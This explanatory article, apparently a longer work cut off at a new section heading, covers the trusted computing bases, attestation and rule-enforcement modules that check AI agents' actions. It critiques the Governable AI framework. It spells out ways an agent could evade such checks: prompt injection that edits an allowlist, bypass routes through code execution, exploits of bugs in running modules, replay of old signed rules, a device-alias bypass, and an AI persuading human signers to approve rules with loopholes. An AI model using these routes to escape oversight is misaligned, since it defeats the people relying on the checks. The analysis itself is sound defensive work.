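# Governance Platforms for AI Agents: Trusted Computing Bases, Attestation and What They Can Guarantee

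## What a governance platform is and what attestation shows

A governance platform for AI agents is the hardware and software that hosts and protects the components that check an agent's actions. It also gives outsiders evidence about those components. The agent is usually a language model connected to outside programs. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, a request to an outside program to send an email, query a database, run a command or make a payment. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) treats each call as an authenticated action, which the agent carries out under its own identity and with the access its credentials allow. A database that receives a query with a valid credential will answer it, whatever text led the model to make the query.

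The platform places a checker between the agent and these programs. The checker compares inputs, outputs or tool calls with rules, then allows, changes or refuses each one. A guardrail is a checker that screens them using fixed rules or a trained classifier. For example, a clinic's agent reads incoming referrals and emails summaries to the clinic's doctors, and a checker refuses any email to an address outside the clinic.

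The hospital that sends the referrals wants to know that this checker exists. The clinic can say that it does, probably truthfully, but the clinic runs the agent, the checker and the machine they both run on, and the hospital can't see any of them. An engineer may have switched the checker off during a fault and forgotten to turn it back on. Restoring a backup may have brought back an old version. A clinic short of money may lie. The hospital can't distinguish any of these cases from a working checker.

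Operators cannot always open their systems to inspection. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. If the agency published its model and scoring rubric, applicants could write for the model and neglect the science, so it has a fair reason to keep both private. Bicakci grants that policy and institutional trust may be reasonable in some settings, but they give an applicant who appeals, or an auditor, no evidence that the agency used the model and rubric it declared. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) makes the broader claim that cloud customers no longer accept the operator as sole guardian of the hardware and expect continuous remote proof. This is weak evidence of demand, because the paper offers no figures and the group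 is an industry body whose members develop the technology that would supply the proof.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Security engineers worked out the requirements for a checker long before there were AI agents. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept strangers out, but the main threat in the study was a user with a valid account who writes a program to take over the operating system. An agent that holds valid credentials and can run commands is in much the same position, whether or not anyone intends harm.

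The study proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted uses in the cells. In the clinic, the agent's row would have "read" under referrals, "send, inside only" under email and an empty cell under payments. Anderson set three requirements for any such mechanism.

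The mechanism must be tamper-proof. Suppose the clinic's agent also has a tool for editing files, and the tool can edit the file that lists the permitted addresses. A hidden instruction in a referral letter could lead the agent to add an address to the list and then send an email to that address. The checker would work as designed and approve the email.

Every action that matters must go through the mechanism, a property security engineers call complete mediation. This usually fails because the agent has another way to take the same action. For example, the email tool goes through the checker, but the agent can also run Python programs, which can connect to a mail server directly. Anderson concludes that any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis.

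The mechanism must also be small enough to analyse and test completely. Forty lines of code that compare an address with a list meet this requirement, but a guardrail that uses a second language model to check whether an email looks proper does not, because nobody can examine billions of learned parameters case by case. Hiring people to attack the system can't replace this analysis. The attackers of the time, called "tiger teams", had succeeded in every known attempt, and Anderson thought a failed attempt would show only that the system's security was unknown.

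The study's own example shows how hard it is to meet all of these requirements at once. The HIS 635, a mainframe of the period, had a hardware check that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the check suspended, so the check did not cover every action. Treating GCOS III as part of the checker would not solve the problem, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. When designers of agent software exempt a component from checking, they too must either accept that the check is incomplete or count the component as part of the checker and analyze it.

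A system's trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. The US Defense Department used the term in its criteria for rating computer systems, published in August 1983 and adopted as a standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. The term is broader than "reference monitor" and also covers systems whose protection mechanism is too large to analyse. Every system that enforces a security policy therefore has a TCB, so buyers need to know how large a product's TCB is and who has examined it.

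What belongs to the TCB depends on the claim. For "no email leaves the clinic", the TCB contains the checker, its list of addresses, the operating system, the processor and any other program that can open a network connection. The language model is outside it, because a checker that meets all three requirements will refuse to send email outside the clinic whatever text the model produces. This is the design's main advantage, since nobody knows how to verify a large language model. For "the summaries are accurate", the TCB includes the model, however well the checker is protected.

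Anderson relied on other measures to identify users reliably, protect the machine physically, protect communication lines and ensure that the hardware works. The hospital cannot assume that any of these measures are in place for a server it has never seen.

### Measurement, the TPM and the TEE

Evidence about a distant machine starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration that the machine has loaded. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same number, while changing even one character gives a quite different one. Nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same number as a given file.

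A program cannot usefully measure itself, because a doctored version could report the hash of the original. So each layer of software measures the next before starting it, a sequence engineers call the chain of trust. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the field's common vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force, though it is not itself a standard. It gives the example of a device with three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and protects the result so that the bootloader cannot alter it. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can go on to measure an application such as the clinic's checker. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so somebody, normally the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

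A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that stores keys and records the measurements. Its specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, became an international standard in 2015 and reached its latest version in March 2026. Software cannot write freely to the registers that hold measurements. It can only extend them:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The register starts at zero, and after the bootloader, the kernel and the checker are measured as m1, m2 and m3, it holds H(H(H(0 ‖ m1) ‖ m2) ‖ m3). Software that loads later can add measurements but cannot undo earlier ones, and changing any of the three measurements, or their order, changes the final value. That value cannot be interpreted by itself, so the machine also keeps a log of the separate measurements, and whoever checks the value recomputes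 it from the log.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM doesn't collect values itself; another component has to send them. A doctored kernel could therefore send the TPM the hash of the approved checker and start a different one. The fraud would still be detectable, because the bootloader had already recorded the doctored kernel's hash. The same argument applies to a doctored bootloader, but not to the read-only code, because no earlier component records that code's hash.

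With a TPM alone, the operating system remains inside the TCB. An administrator of the clinic's server, or a cloud company employee with the same powers, could wait until the checker is running and change it in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the processor encrypts, is meant to prevent this. The operating system cannot read or alter what is inside, and neither can the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. The hardware also measures the area's contents at launch. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM and Amazon among the suppliers of commercial versions.

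The Trusted Computing Group notes that machine-learning work moves from the main processor to accelerators, so the protection must also cover the path between the two. New accelerators support encrypted links that end inside the protected area. A guardrail with a large classifier may need these links, but a checker with a few fixed rules does not.

### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation is a signed report of measurements that lets a distant party check what a machine is running. In AI governance, "attestation" can also mean a company's documented approval of a model, a use that RAND covers too. This second kind requires no special hardware and proves nothing about a running machine.

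Birkholz and colleagues distinguish three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here the clinic's server. The verifier appraises that evidence and produces a result for the relying party. The relying party uses that result to make a decision; here it is the hospital, which has to decide whether to send its records. Two further roles support the verifier. An endorser, normally the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. One organisation may fill several of these roles.

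With a TEE the procedure runs as follows.

1. The server loads the checker into the TEE.
2. The hardware hashes the code and configuration as they load.
3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, or nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce together, with a private key that other software on the server cannot read.
5. The verifier checks the signature and then the chain of certificates that leads from the signing key to the manufacturer's root key, which it already trusts. It also checks that no certificate on the way has lost its validity.
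6. The verifier compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the measurement with the reference value for the approved checker.

If everything matches, the verifier reports success and the hospital can send its records. The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the clinic could save one good report and present it for years, no matter what the server was running by then.

The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the clinic's server gets a result from the verifier, keeps it and presents it to any hospital that asks. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result. The passport model saves work when there are many hospitals, but the result may be out of date by the time it is used.

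A separate verifier is mostly a convenience. A 2026 draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* starts from the premise that relying parties can't realistically all be expected to appraise such complex evidence themselves. A separate verifier also concentrates power, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change its policy or reference values compromises the whole process. Somebody also has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group observes that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only writes results to a log that nobody reads.

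### One changed line and one approved mistake

Suppose that the clinic's checker is a short script with this line in it:

`refuse unless the address ends in "clinic.example"`

An auditor has read and approved the script, and the verifier holds its hash, A, as the reference value. One night somebody at the clinic adds an exception for a single address at a data broker. The next time the server loads the checker, the measurement is B. The signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, but verification fails because B is not A, and the hospital holds back its records. The mismatch shows only that something differs, and correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would have produced the same result.

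The auditor missed a fault in the approved line itself, which also accepts `lee@otherclinic.example` because that address ends in "clinic.example". If a malicious letter leads the agent to write there, the email will go out and every attestation will succeed, because the server has loaded exactly the code that the auditor approved. When the clinic fixes the fault, the measurement changes to C, and verification fails until the reference value provider approves the new version.

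| Version of the checker | Measurement | Verification | Email to the data broker | Email to `otherclinic.example` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, with the fault | A | passes | refused | goes out |
| With the broker's address added | B | fails | goes out | goes out |
| Repaired, awaiting approval | C | fails | refused | refused |

Only the repaired version keeps email inside the clinic, and it currently fails. Bicakci makes the same distinction for grant scoring, where attestation can show that the correct model and rubric processed the unmodified application, but not that the decision was good. The Trusted Computing Group says a software hash is meaningful only when it is linked to something real, such as an audit. Publishing each version in a transparency log, a public append-only record, at least prevents an operator from secretly swapping versions.

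### What the server loaded and what it is running now

Bicakci defines the measurement as a hash of the TEE's initial code and configuration. The clinic's checker may then run for weeks. In that time it may fetch a new list of addresses, or an attacker may exploit a bug in how it reads email and take control of it. Neither event changes the measurement the hardware made at the start.

A fresh nonce does not help here, though it is easy to suppose that it does. It shows that the hardware signed the report after the verifier sent the challenge. The values in the report can be much older. Birkholz and colleagues mention measurements from boot time that a device keeps in storage until it has a network connection and a nonce. For a verifier that needs to know the age of the measurement itself, they give a test that amounts to this:

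(time of appraisal − time of sending the nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

Suppose the server loaded the checker at 08:00, and the verifier sends a nonce at 14:00 and appraises the report two seconds later. The nonce is two seconds old, but the measurement is six hours old. A verifier that applies the full test with a one-hour threshold will reject the report, while one that checks only the nonce will accept it. The attester supplies the measurement's age, so the full test works only if the verifier already trusts the attester to report time correctly.

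Measuring more often narrows the gap but cannot close it, because the machine's state may change immediately after the signature. A designer can also require the platform to measure each new list of rules before the checker uses it. Another approach is to attest behaviour, by signing evidence of what the agent did as well as what the server loaded.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model weights can produce different outputs from the same input. They add that the short-lived certificates cloud systems issue to running programs similarly authenticate "the container and not the content". Even if nothing in the clinic's server changed after 08:00, the hospital would not know what the agent was going to write at 14:00.

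### What every attestation assumes

A successful attestation is good evidence only if several other things are true, and the verifier has to take most of them on trust.

- The manufacturer has kept its keys safe. Factories often create a device's signing key outside the device and copy it in. Anyone who steals the key, there or later, can forge evidence. The protection that Birkholz and colleagues describe ranges from secure areas within the silicon to a building with locked doors.
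- The firmware and the processor work as the manufacturer claims. They make the measurement and enforce the isolation, so a fault in them can produce a false report that passes every check.
- No hostile person has physical access to the machine. Possession of a device opens the way to a number of attacks, and Birkholz and colleagues note that one might therefore trust a device on one's own premises and distrust the same model elsewhere. This assumption is awkward for a governance platform, because the operator, whose word the outsider hoped not to need, often has the machine in its own building.
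- The reference values are correct. They have to come from the right source, reach the verifier unaltered and belong to code that somebody competent has examined.

Researchers have broken the protection of commercial TEEs, and the Trusted Computing Group accepts that a malicious host remains a real risk. If a fault is in firmware, the manufacturer issues a corrected version, and verifiers tighten their policies so that only machines with the correction pass. Attestation then helps an operator find the machines that still need it. The Trusted Computing Group counts this among the main uses of attestation, especially for faults that could make a device misreport its own state. If an attacker may have obtained a signing key, new firmware is not enough, because an attacker who has the key can keep signing false reports elsewhere. The manufacturer must revoke the certificate for that key and provide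 a new one.

Revocation protects only those who check for it, so Birkholz and colleagues make verifiers and relying parties responsible for checking the whole certificate path, including revocations. Until the manufacturer learns of a fault, a compromised machine can produce the same report as a sound one. Operators also have a reason to be lenient. The Trusted Computing Group says that one wrong attestation failure can condemn hardware worth millions, and it wants failures to reflect real problems rather than bugs in the attestation process.

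### Five questions for any governance platform

The hospital first asked whether the clinic had a checker. A useful answer has to cover five separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

1. Which code is loaded? Remote attestation addresses this directly, on the assumptions about keys, firmware, custody and reference values.
2. Did the check run? A checker can sit in memory and do nothing. For any particular email, somebody has to show that this checker examined that email and returned a decision. The evidence must also belong to the machine in question, since an operator could otherwise present a report from a better one.
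3. Did every action pass through it? A thousand records of checked emails are no evidence about an email that left by another route. The answer depends on how the operator has arranged the agent's tools, credentials and network connections, and much of that may lie outside the code that the TEE measures.
4. Are the rules right? Somebody has to read the rules, test them and compare them with what the clinic and the hospital actually want. The hash of a bad rule is as valid as the hash of a good one.
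5. Is the result acceptable? Kurtz and Krawiecka observe that a series of individually authorised steps may produce an outcome that no single authorisation contemplated. A single permitted step can also go wrong. The clinic's agent may write only to the clinic's own doctors, exactly as the rules require, and still leave the word "urgent" out of a summary.

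## Governable AI: a rule checker protected by trusted hardware

The clinic's checker guards an email tool. Governable AI, a framework that Wang and colleagues proposed in August 2025, puts the same kind of checker between an AI and a machine that can injure people. Their main example is a self-driving car. They claim that even an AI of unlimited intelligence could not get past the checker, and they offer a formal proof.

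Control engineers have used a similar arrangement for years. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a safety filter that sits between a complex controller and the machine, monitors the machine's state and intervenes when necessary. In one version, the Simplex approach, a backup controller takes over. Governable AI also protects the filter, using digital signatures and a TPM, a chip that records what software a computer loads.

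### The module, the rules and the platform

The checker, called the rule enforcement module (REM), contains an interpreter and a rule engine. Specialists such as transport experts draft the governance rules in a restricted language close to ordinary prose, and a public body such as a traffic agency approves them. The interpreter translates the rules into a formal version, which the rule engine applies to every command. The rules are stored in a separate data file, so the agency can change them without changing the program.

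Wang and colleagues deliberately keep the rule language weak. It allows no probabilities and no recursion (rules that refer back to themselves), so every rule amounts to a Boolean expression, a decision tree or a finite state machine. The engine's answer depends only on a limited number of discrete inputs. If the speed is one of 1,024 values and the requested steering angle is one of 4,096, a tester can try all 4.2 million combinations, which is the complete testing that Anderson asked for in 1972. But each further sensor with 1,024 values multiplies the work by 1,024, and nobody could test a rule that takes a camera image as input by trying every possible image.

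The "governable secure super-platform" protects the module and the rules. Its central part is the controller, a Linux computer with a TPM. Only the controller connects to the car's sensors and to its actuators, the devices that steer and brake. The platform also includes two offline signing terminals, one for the module and one for the rules, which their owners can leave switched off between uses. Each authorised signer holds a USB key with a chip that creates the signer's private key, signs with it and never releases it.

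### One command from the AI to the steering

Wang and colleagues give a maximum steering angle that depends on speed as an example of a clear rule. The numbers here are illustrative. If a car with wheelbase L (the distance between its front and rear axles) turns its front wheels by an angle θ at speed v, and the tyres don't slip, its sideways acceleration is about v² tan θ / L. A rule that caps this acceleration at a therefore sets the largest permitted angle by

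tan θ = aL / v²

With a cap of 4 m/s², a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), tan θ is 0.028 and the limit is about 1.6 degrees.

The AI, on its own computer, requests 5 degrees. The controller's operating system passes the request to the module. The module reads the speed from the sensor, the rule engine works out the limit, and the module sends 1.6 degrees to the steering. The AI cannot send the original request directly, because the operating system lets only the module open the port to the actuators.

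The module can also reject a command completely, and then it sends nothing to the actuators. This is not always safe. If the module rejects a badly formed braking command, for example, a moving car carries on at the same speed. In the Simplex approach, the backup controller handles this problem, but Governable AI leaves it to the rules. Wang and colleagues treat silence from the AI as a command to do nothing, which the module checks like any other command. A rule could therefore turn silence into gentle braking, but someone has to write that rule.

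### One rule update

Suppose the traffic agency wants a winter cap of 3 m/s², which would lower the limit at 20 m/s to about 1.2 degrees. The update goes as follows.

1. An authorised signer plugs the USB key into the offline terminal and starts the signing program.
2. The program computes the hash of the new rule file and sends it to the chip in the key.
3. The chip signs the hash with the private key.
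4. Somebody copies the file and its signature to the car. The connection need not be secure, because any change on the way will show up in the next step.
5. The module computes the hash of the file it received, and checks it against the signature with a public key built into the module.
6. If the two match and the version number is in order, the module loads the new rules.

The module must check the version number because last summer's rule file still has a valid signature. Without this check, an attacker could resend that file and restore the higher cap. The module must also store the latest version number where an attacker cannot reset it.

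The agency can require M of its N authorised signers to approve each update, and Wang and colleagues suggest a parliamentary majority as one use. If three of five must approve, a thief with one stolen key can't pass an update, and a bad rule needs three dishonest or mistaken signers. However, three absent signers can delay an urgent repair. Requiring four of five makes a bad rule harder to pass but also lets any two signers block a good one.

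Multiple signatures don't help much if all the signers make the same mistake or see the same wrong text. The terminal is offline, but somebody probably drafted the rules on an ordinary office computer. If an attacker changed the file there, the chips will sign the changed version unless the signers reread it on the terminal and notice the change.

### Three threats and three assumptions

The design covers three kinds of dangerous behaviour. The AI may misjudge a situation, act under an outsider's manipulation, or attack the controls. The module handles misjudgment and manipulation the same way, because it checks the command, not the AI's reason for sending it. Wang and colleagues identify two ways this check can fail, through a bug in the module or a gap in the rules. They add seven more for an AI that attacks the controls. It could bypass the module, or compromise the module, the operating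 system, the trusted hardware platform or the signing program. It could also alter the rule file or steal a signing key.

The answer to these nine attack paths depends on three assumptions.

- H1: the AI and the critical application run on physically separate devices.
- H2: attacks come only through software, including over a network. An AI that sends a robot to solder wires onto the steering motor is outside the model.
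- H3: humans can write safety rules that cover the known and foreseeable risks.

Most of the seven attacks then reduce to an attack on the trusted hardware. To bypass the module, for example, an AI on a separate device would have to take over the controller's operating system, which the TPM platform checks at startup. Wang and colleagues argue that the platform can also protect itself as long as H2 holds. The defense therefore depends heavily on H2, an assumption that is reasonable for a server in a guarded building but less so for a car, which its owner can open and which spends days in garages.

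None of the nine paths involves influencing the signers' judgment. If an AI drafts a rule with a subtle loophole and persuades the agency to approve it, every signature will be genuine and the AI will have attacked neither the software nor the hardware.

### The proof in plain steps

In the proof, rectify(c, r, s) is the command a correct checker returns when it applies rules r to command c while the car is in state s.

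1. By H3 there is a rule set Q such that, for every command c and every state s, rectify(c, Q, s) is acceptable in s.
2. The genuine module computes rectify without error.
3. The controller checks the module's signature before loading it. A signature fits only one hash, and a hash fits only one file, so the loaded module is the genuine one.
4. The module checks the rule file in the same way, so the loaded rules are Q.
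5. The running module therefore turns every command c into rectify(c, Q, s).
6. By step 1 that command is acceptable, whatever the AI requested.

Steps 3 and 4 are useful because the signature check will fail if somebody swaps the module or edits the rules. But whether the final command is acceptable depends entirely on step 1. If the agency signed a file containing only the rule "set the steering to 30 degrees" in place of Q, the signature checks would work exactly as before, and the car would turn its wheels to 30 degrees at any speed.

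The proof also requires more than H3 provides. As worded, H3 is about what people are able to do, and it covers known and foreseeable risks, but its formal version is that some rule set works in every possible state. That is a much stronger claim, and nobody has shown that it holds for driving. Even if such a rule set exists, step 4 requires the agency to have found and signed it.

Step 2 is an assumption about engineering. Wang and colleagues argue that the module is simple enough to test exhaustively or verify formally, and they are probably right for a small program with a few numerical inputs. But they also recommend building it on existing rule engines such as Drools, Prolog and CLIPS, a NASA system with a record of use in spacecraft. These are large general-purpose systems, and Prolog allows the recursion that the rule language forbids. Long service is good evidence that a system is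 reliable in ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it can withstand an attacker searching for an untested input.

The interpreter needs the same scrutiny, because the agency reads the rules in near-ordinary language but the engine runs a translation of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark in which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the meaning. A conventional interpreter for a restricted language should do much better, so the result is mainly a reason not to use a language model for this job.

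A formal guarantee always depends on assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. Governable AI sensibly avoids the difficulty of predicting the AI's behaviour by proving nothing about the AI, but it has a weakness, because one of its assumptions already includes most of what it sets out to prove.

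### Unlimited intelligence and limited computers

Wang and colleagues say that cryptography remains unbreakable even for an adversary with "infinite intelligence", as long as the usual cryptographic assumptions hold. Those assumptions are about how much computing an attack takes. For example, the proof treats two different files as always having different hashes, but some files must share a hash because there are many more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit hashes. The rule file is protected because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Similarly, a computer with unlimited time could find a private key by trying every possible key until one matched the public key.

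The claim makes more sense for an extremely intelligent AI with limited computing power. Even then, a clever enough attacker might find a faster way to break the signatures, and nobody has proved that none exists. Researchers already know a fast way to break the schemes that Wang and colleagues list (RSA-3072, ECDSA and Ed25519), but it needs a large quantum computer. Designers can switch to newer schemes that should resist this attack. The proof therefore covers an AI that cannot break the chosen signatures, however clever it is otherwise.

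Such an AI would probably leave the signatures alone and look for a bug.

### Bugs in genuine software

The signature checks happen only when the controller starts and when it opens a protected file, so they have the same gap as the clinic's measurement at launch. If a command of an unexpected length could overwrite part of the running module's memory, the AI could change the steering cap there from 4 to 40 without changing the signed file on disk.

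The operating system has the same problem on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues guard against a compromised operating system by checking that the controller has started the approved one, but an approved system can contain an undiscovered flaw. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) mentions a recent example called Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary program gain administrator powers and that had gone unnoticed for nearly ten years. A controller running that kernel would have passed every check in the design.

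H1 makes such an attack harder. Copy Fail is useful only to an attacker who can already run a program on the controller. The AI is on another machine, so it would first need a bug in the part of the module that reads commands. Designers can make that part very small, for example by having it accept only fixed-length messages with one number for steering and one for braking. Formally verifying the module would also help.

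### The map test

To test the module, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to plan routes across square maps with passable and impassable cells. They generated 10 random maps of each size and ran each map 10 times, for 100 runs per size. In one condition the model worked alone. In the other, the module checked each step, blocked any move off the passable cells and returned the reason to the model, which then planned again until it produced a legal step.

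| Map size | Model alone | Model with the module and re-planning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The results support a narrower conclusion than that of Wang and colleagues, who conclude that the module prevents violations without reducing what the AI can do. The module refuses every move off the road, so the absence of illegal moves follows from the design. The improvement in finished routes is more interesting, but the checker was not the only difference between the two conditions. With the module, the model also received an explanation of each error and as many further attempts as it needed. A fairer comparison would have given the model working alone the same number of attempts.

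The task also leaves a lot of room for error, unlike driving in traffic, where a car cannot keep trying until it gets a move right. A program that moved at random would eventually get to any reachable destination on a small map, as long as something kept it on the road and the number of moves was unlimited.

Results like these may not carry over to harder tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a checker blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents carrying out customer transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study. The maps, by contrast, had only one kind of violation, which the rule covered completely.

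An AI can get past some checkers by trying repeatedly, though not the one in Governable AI. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a checker that wrongly admits each dangerous action with a probability of 5 per cent. If the AI proposes ten dangerous actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. After fifty attempts it is about 92 per cent. A fixed rule has no random errors, so if it correctly forbids an action, it will forbid it every time. This is a good argument for the deterministic rules in Governable AI over a classifier that is usually right.

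### The tampering and access tests

Wang and colleagues also tested the protection on Linux. When they altered the module's program file, the system blocked it from running and logged an invalid signature. When they altered the rule file, the system blocked it from being opened. When a process named "malicious_ai" tried to open the actuator port, the kernel blocked it because it was not the module.

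These tests show that standard Linux tools can enforce the basic protections, but not how well the system would resist a capable adversary. Each attack was the most direct one available. Nobody tried to exploit a bug in the running module, send an old rule file with a valid signature or mislead a signer. GPT-4o-mini was not an adversary in the map test either, and Wang and colleagues attribute its failures mainly to its limited abilities.

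A better attacker might get past the code that Wang and colleagues published for the access test. The code compares the name of the file that a process opens with the name of the actuator port, and refuses access if they match and the process is not the module. On Linux, a process with administrator rights can normally create a second file with a different name for the same device. Unless something else prevents this, the published check would let the process through, although Wang and colleagues say that it also stops processes with administrator rights. This would be easy to fix, but a defender has to think of the problem first, and the threat model includes an opponent who may be much better than any human at finding such problems.

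### When the speed reading is wrong

Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 m/s, but its speed sensor is stuck at 10 m/s. The rule engine calculates tan θ = 4 × 2.8 / 10² = 0.112, a limit of about 6.4 degrees, so it passes the request for 5 degrees unchanged. At the car's real speed, that angle requires a sideways acceleration of about 12.5 m/s², three times the cap and more than ordinary tyres can grip. The car slides off the road, although the module and the rules are genuine and the arithmetic is correct.

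The proof does not exclude this, because it uses the same s for both the state the module works with and the state in which the command must be acceptable. When a sensor is faulty, these differ, and the module guarantees only a command that would be acceptable at 10 m/s. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) makes the general point that, for robots and other physical systems, proving that a program meets a correct specification does not make its actions safe if its information about the world is false.

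A cleverer rule cannot fully repair a bad reading. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any checker. Take a turn that is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Let α be the probability that the checker admits a dangerous action in the second situation, and β the probability that it refuses the safe turn in the first. Let δ measure how well the checker's information separates the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

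α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the sensor reads 10 m/s whether the car is travelling at 10 or 20 m/s, and the checker has no other information, δ is 0. If the checker refuses the 5-degree turn at most 5 per cent of the time at 10 m/s, it then has at least a 95 per cent chance of allowing the same turn at 20 m/s, when it is dangerous.

A second, independent speed measurement would raise δ. If it exposed the fault nine times out of ten and never raised a false alarm, α + β could fall to 0.1. The designer could also permit only steering angles that are safe at both speeds, which are those of at most 1.6 degrees, but the car would then have a turning radius of 100 metres and could not get round a street corner.

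Speed is one of the easier things to measure. Wang and colleagues also give "slow down or brake when encountering obstacles" as an example of a rule that people can state clearly. To apply it, the module needs information about obstacles, which in a self-driving car usually comes from a neural network that interprets camera images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a network that misplaces the lane markings in fog, so that a controller that is safe with perfect perception loses its guarantee. The trusted computing base for the claim that the car brakes for obstacles therefore includes a large learned model, even though the design keeps the AI that plans the route outside it.

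### When the rule is wrong

Now suppose the sensor works. The car is travelling at 20 m/s when a lorry stops across its lane 20 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would need 25 metres to stop, so braking can't prevent a collision. The car could avoid the lorry by moving 3 metres sideways within one second. This takes a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² and a steering angle of about 2.4 degrees, which good tyres on a dry road can manage. The AI requests 2.4 degrees, but the module cuts the request to 1.6, so the car moves only about 2 metres sideways and hits the lorry.

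The system worked as its designers intended, but the agency's rule, which was sensible for ordinary driving, was wrong at that moment. An exception for emergencies would help, but the module would then have to decide what counts as one. A false report of a lorry, either from the perception system or from an AI attempting a dangerous turn, would be enough to lift the cap.

Specifications also go wrong in this way in better-defined fields. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved correct. The specification for one encryption routine was right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The automatic checks all confirmed that the code could not crash, and only tests against known answers revealed the error. A published standard defined the right answers in that case, but no such standard covers every driving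 situation. Some rules are still easier to write than others. *When the World Is the Test Suite* lists speed limits and geofences, which keep a machine inside a fixed area, as easy to specify, and the intent behind a new instruction as hard.

Wang and colleagues reply that the agency can update the rules through the signing procedure when it finds a gap. They also argue that whether the rules are complete is not a technical question. They aim to stop an AI from breaking the rules that people have made, and they leave the content of those rules to the professional bodies with the expertise and authority to write them.

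The second reply is partly right. Engineers should not decide on their own how much risk a car may impose on pedestrians, and a system that reliably enforces a public decision would be valuable even if the decision were imperfect. But much of what makes a rule adequate is technical, including tyre grip, sensor accuracy and what happens when two rules conflict. And if the framework doesn't cover whether the rules are adequate, it can claim to guarantee compliance but not safety. The first reply is sound for faults that people discover in time. If a collision reveals the fault, an update can only help cars that meet a lorry after somebody has investigated the collision, drafted an exception and gathered the signatures.

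### The five questions

1. Which code is loaded? The design gives its strongest answer here. The controller refuses to load a module or rule file without a valid signature, provided that the keys and the trusted hardware are sound. This protection is local, so an insurer or a regulator would still need remote attestation to confirm it from a distance, which the TPM could support.
2. Did the check run? If only the module can reach the actuators, any command that moved the steering must have passed through it. To reconstruct an accident, an investigator would also want a signed record of each request, the speed reading and the module's decision. The logs from the tests cover refused files and refused access.
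3. Did every action pass through it? This depends on H1, on the wiring and on an operating system without exploitable flaws. The answer also covers only what the designer has counted as an actuator. If the car's AI can send messages, it can ask a person or another computer to do something that the module would have refused.
4. Are the rules right? The framework assumes that they are. Signatures and M-of-N approval establish who approved a rule, which at least tells the public whom to hold responsible.
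5. Is the result acceptable? The module judges one command at a time, and a journey can fail although every command was legal. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most safety filters for vehicles check local matters such as collisions and road boundaries. It proposes to check as well whether a high-level command leaves the car able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. A steering limit does none of this, and a car that obeys it perfectly can still run out of charge on a motorway.

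## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and AgentKernel: checks inside or outside the agent's process

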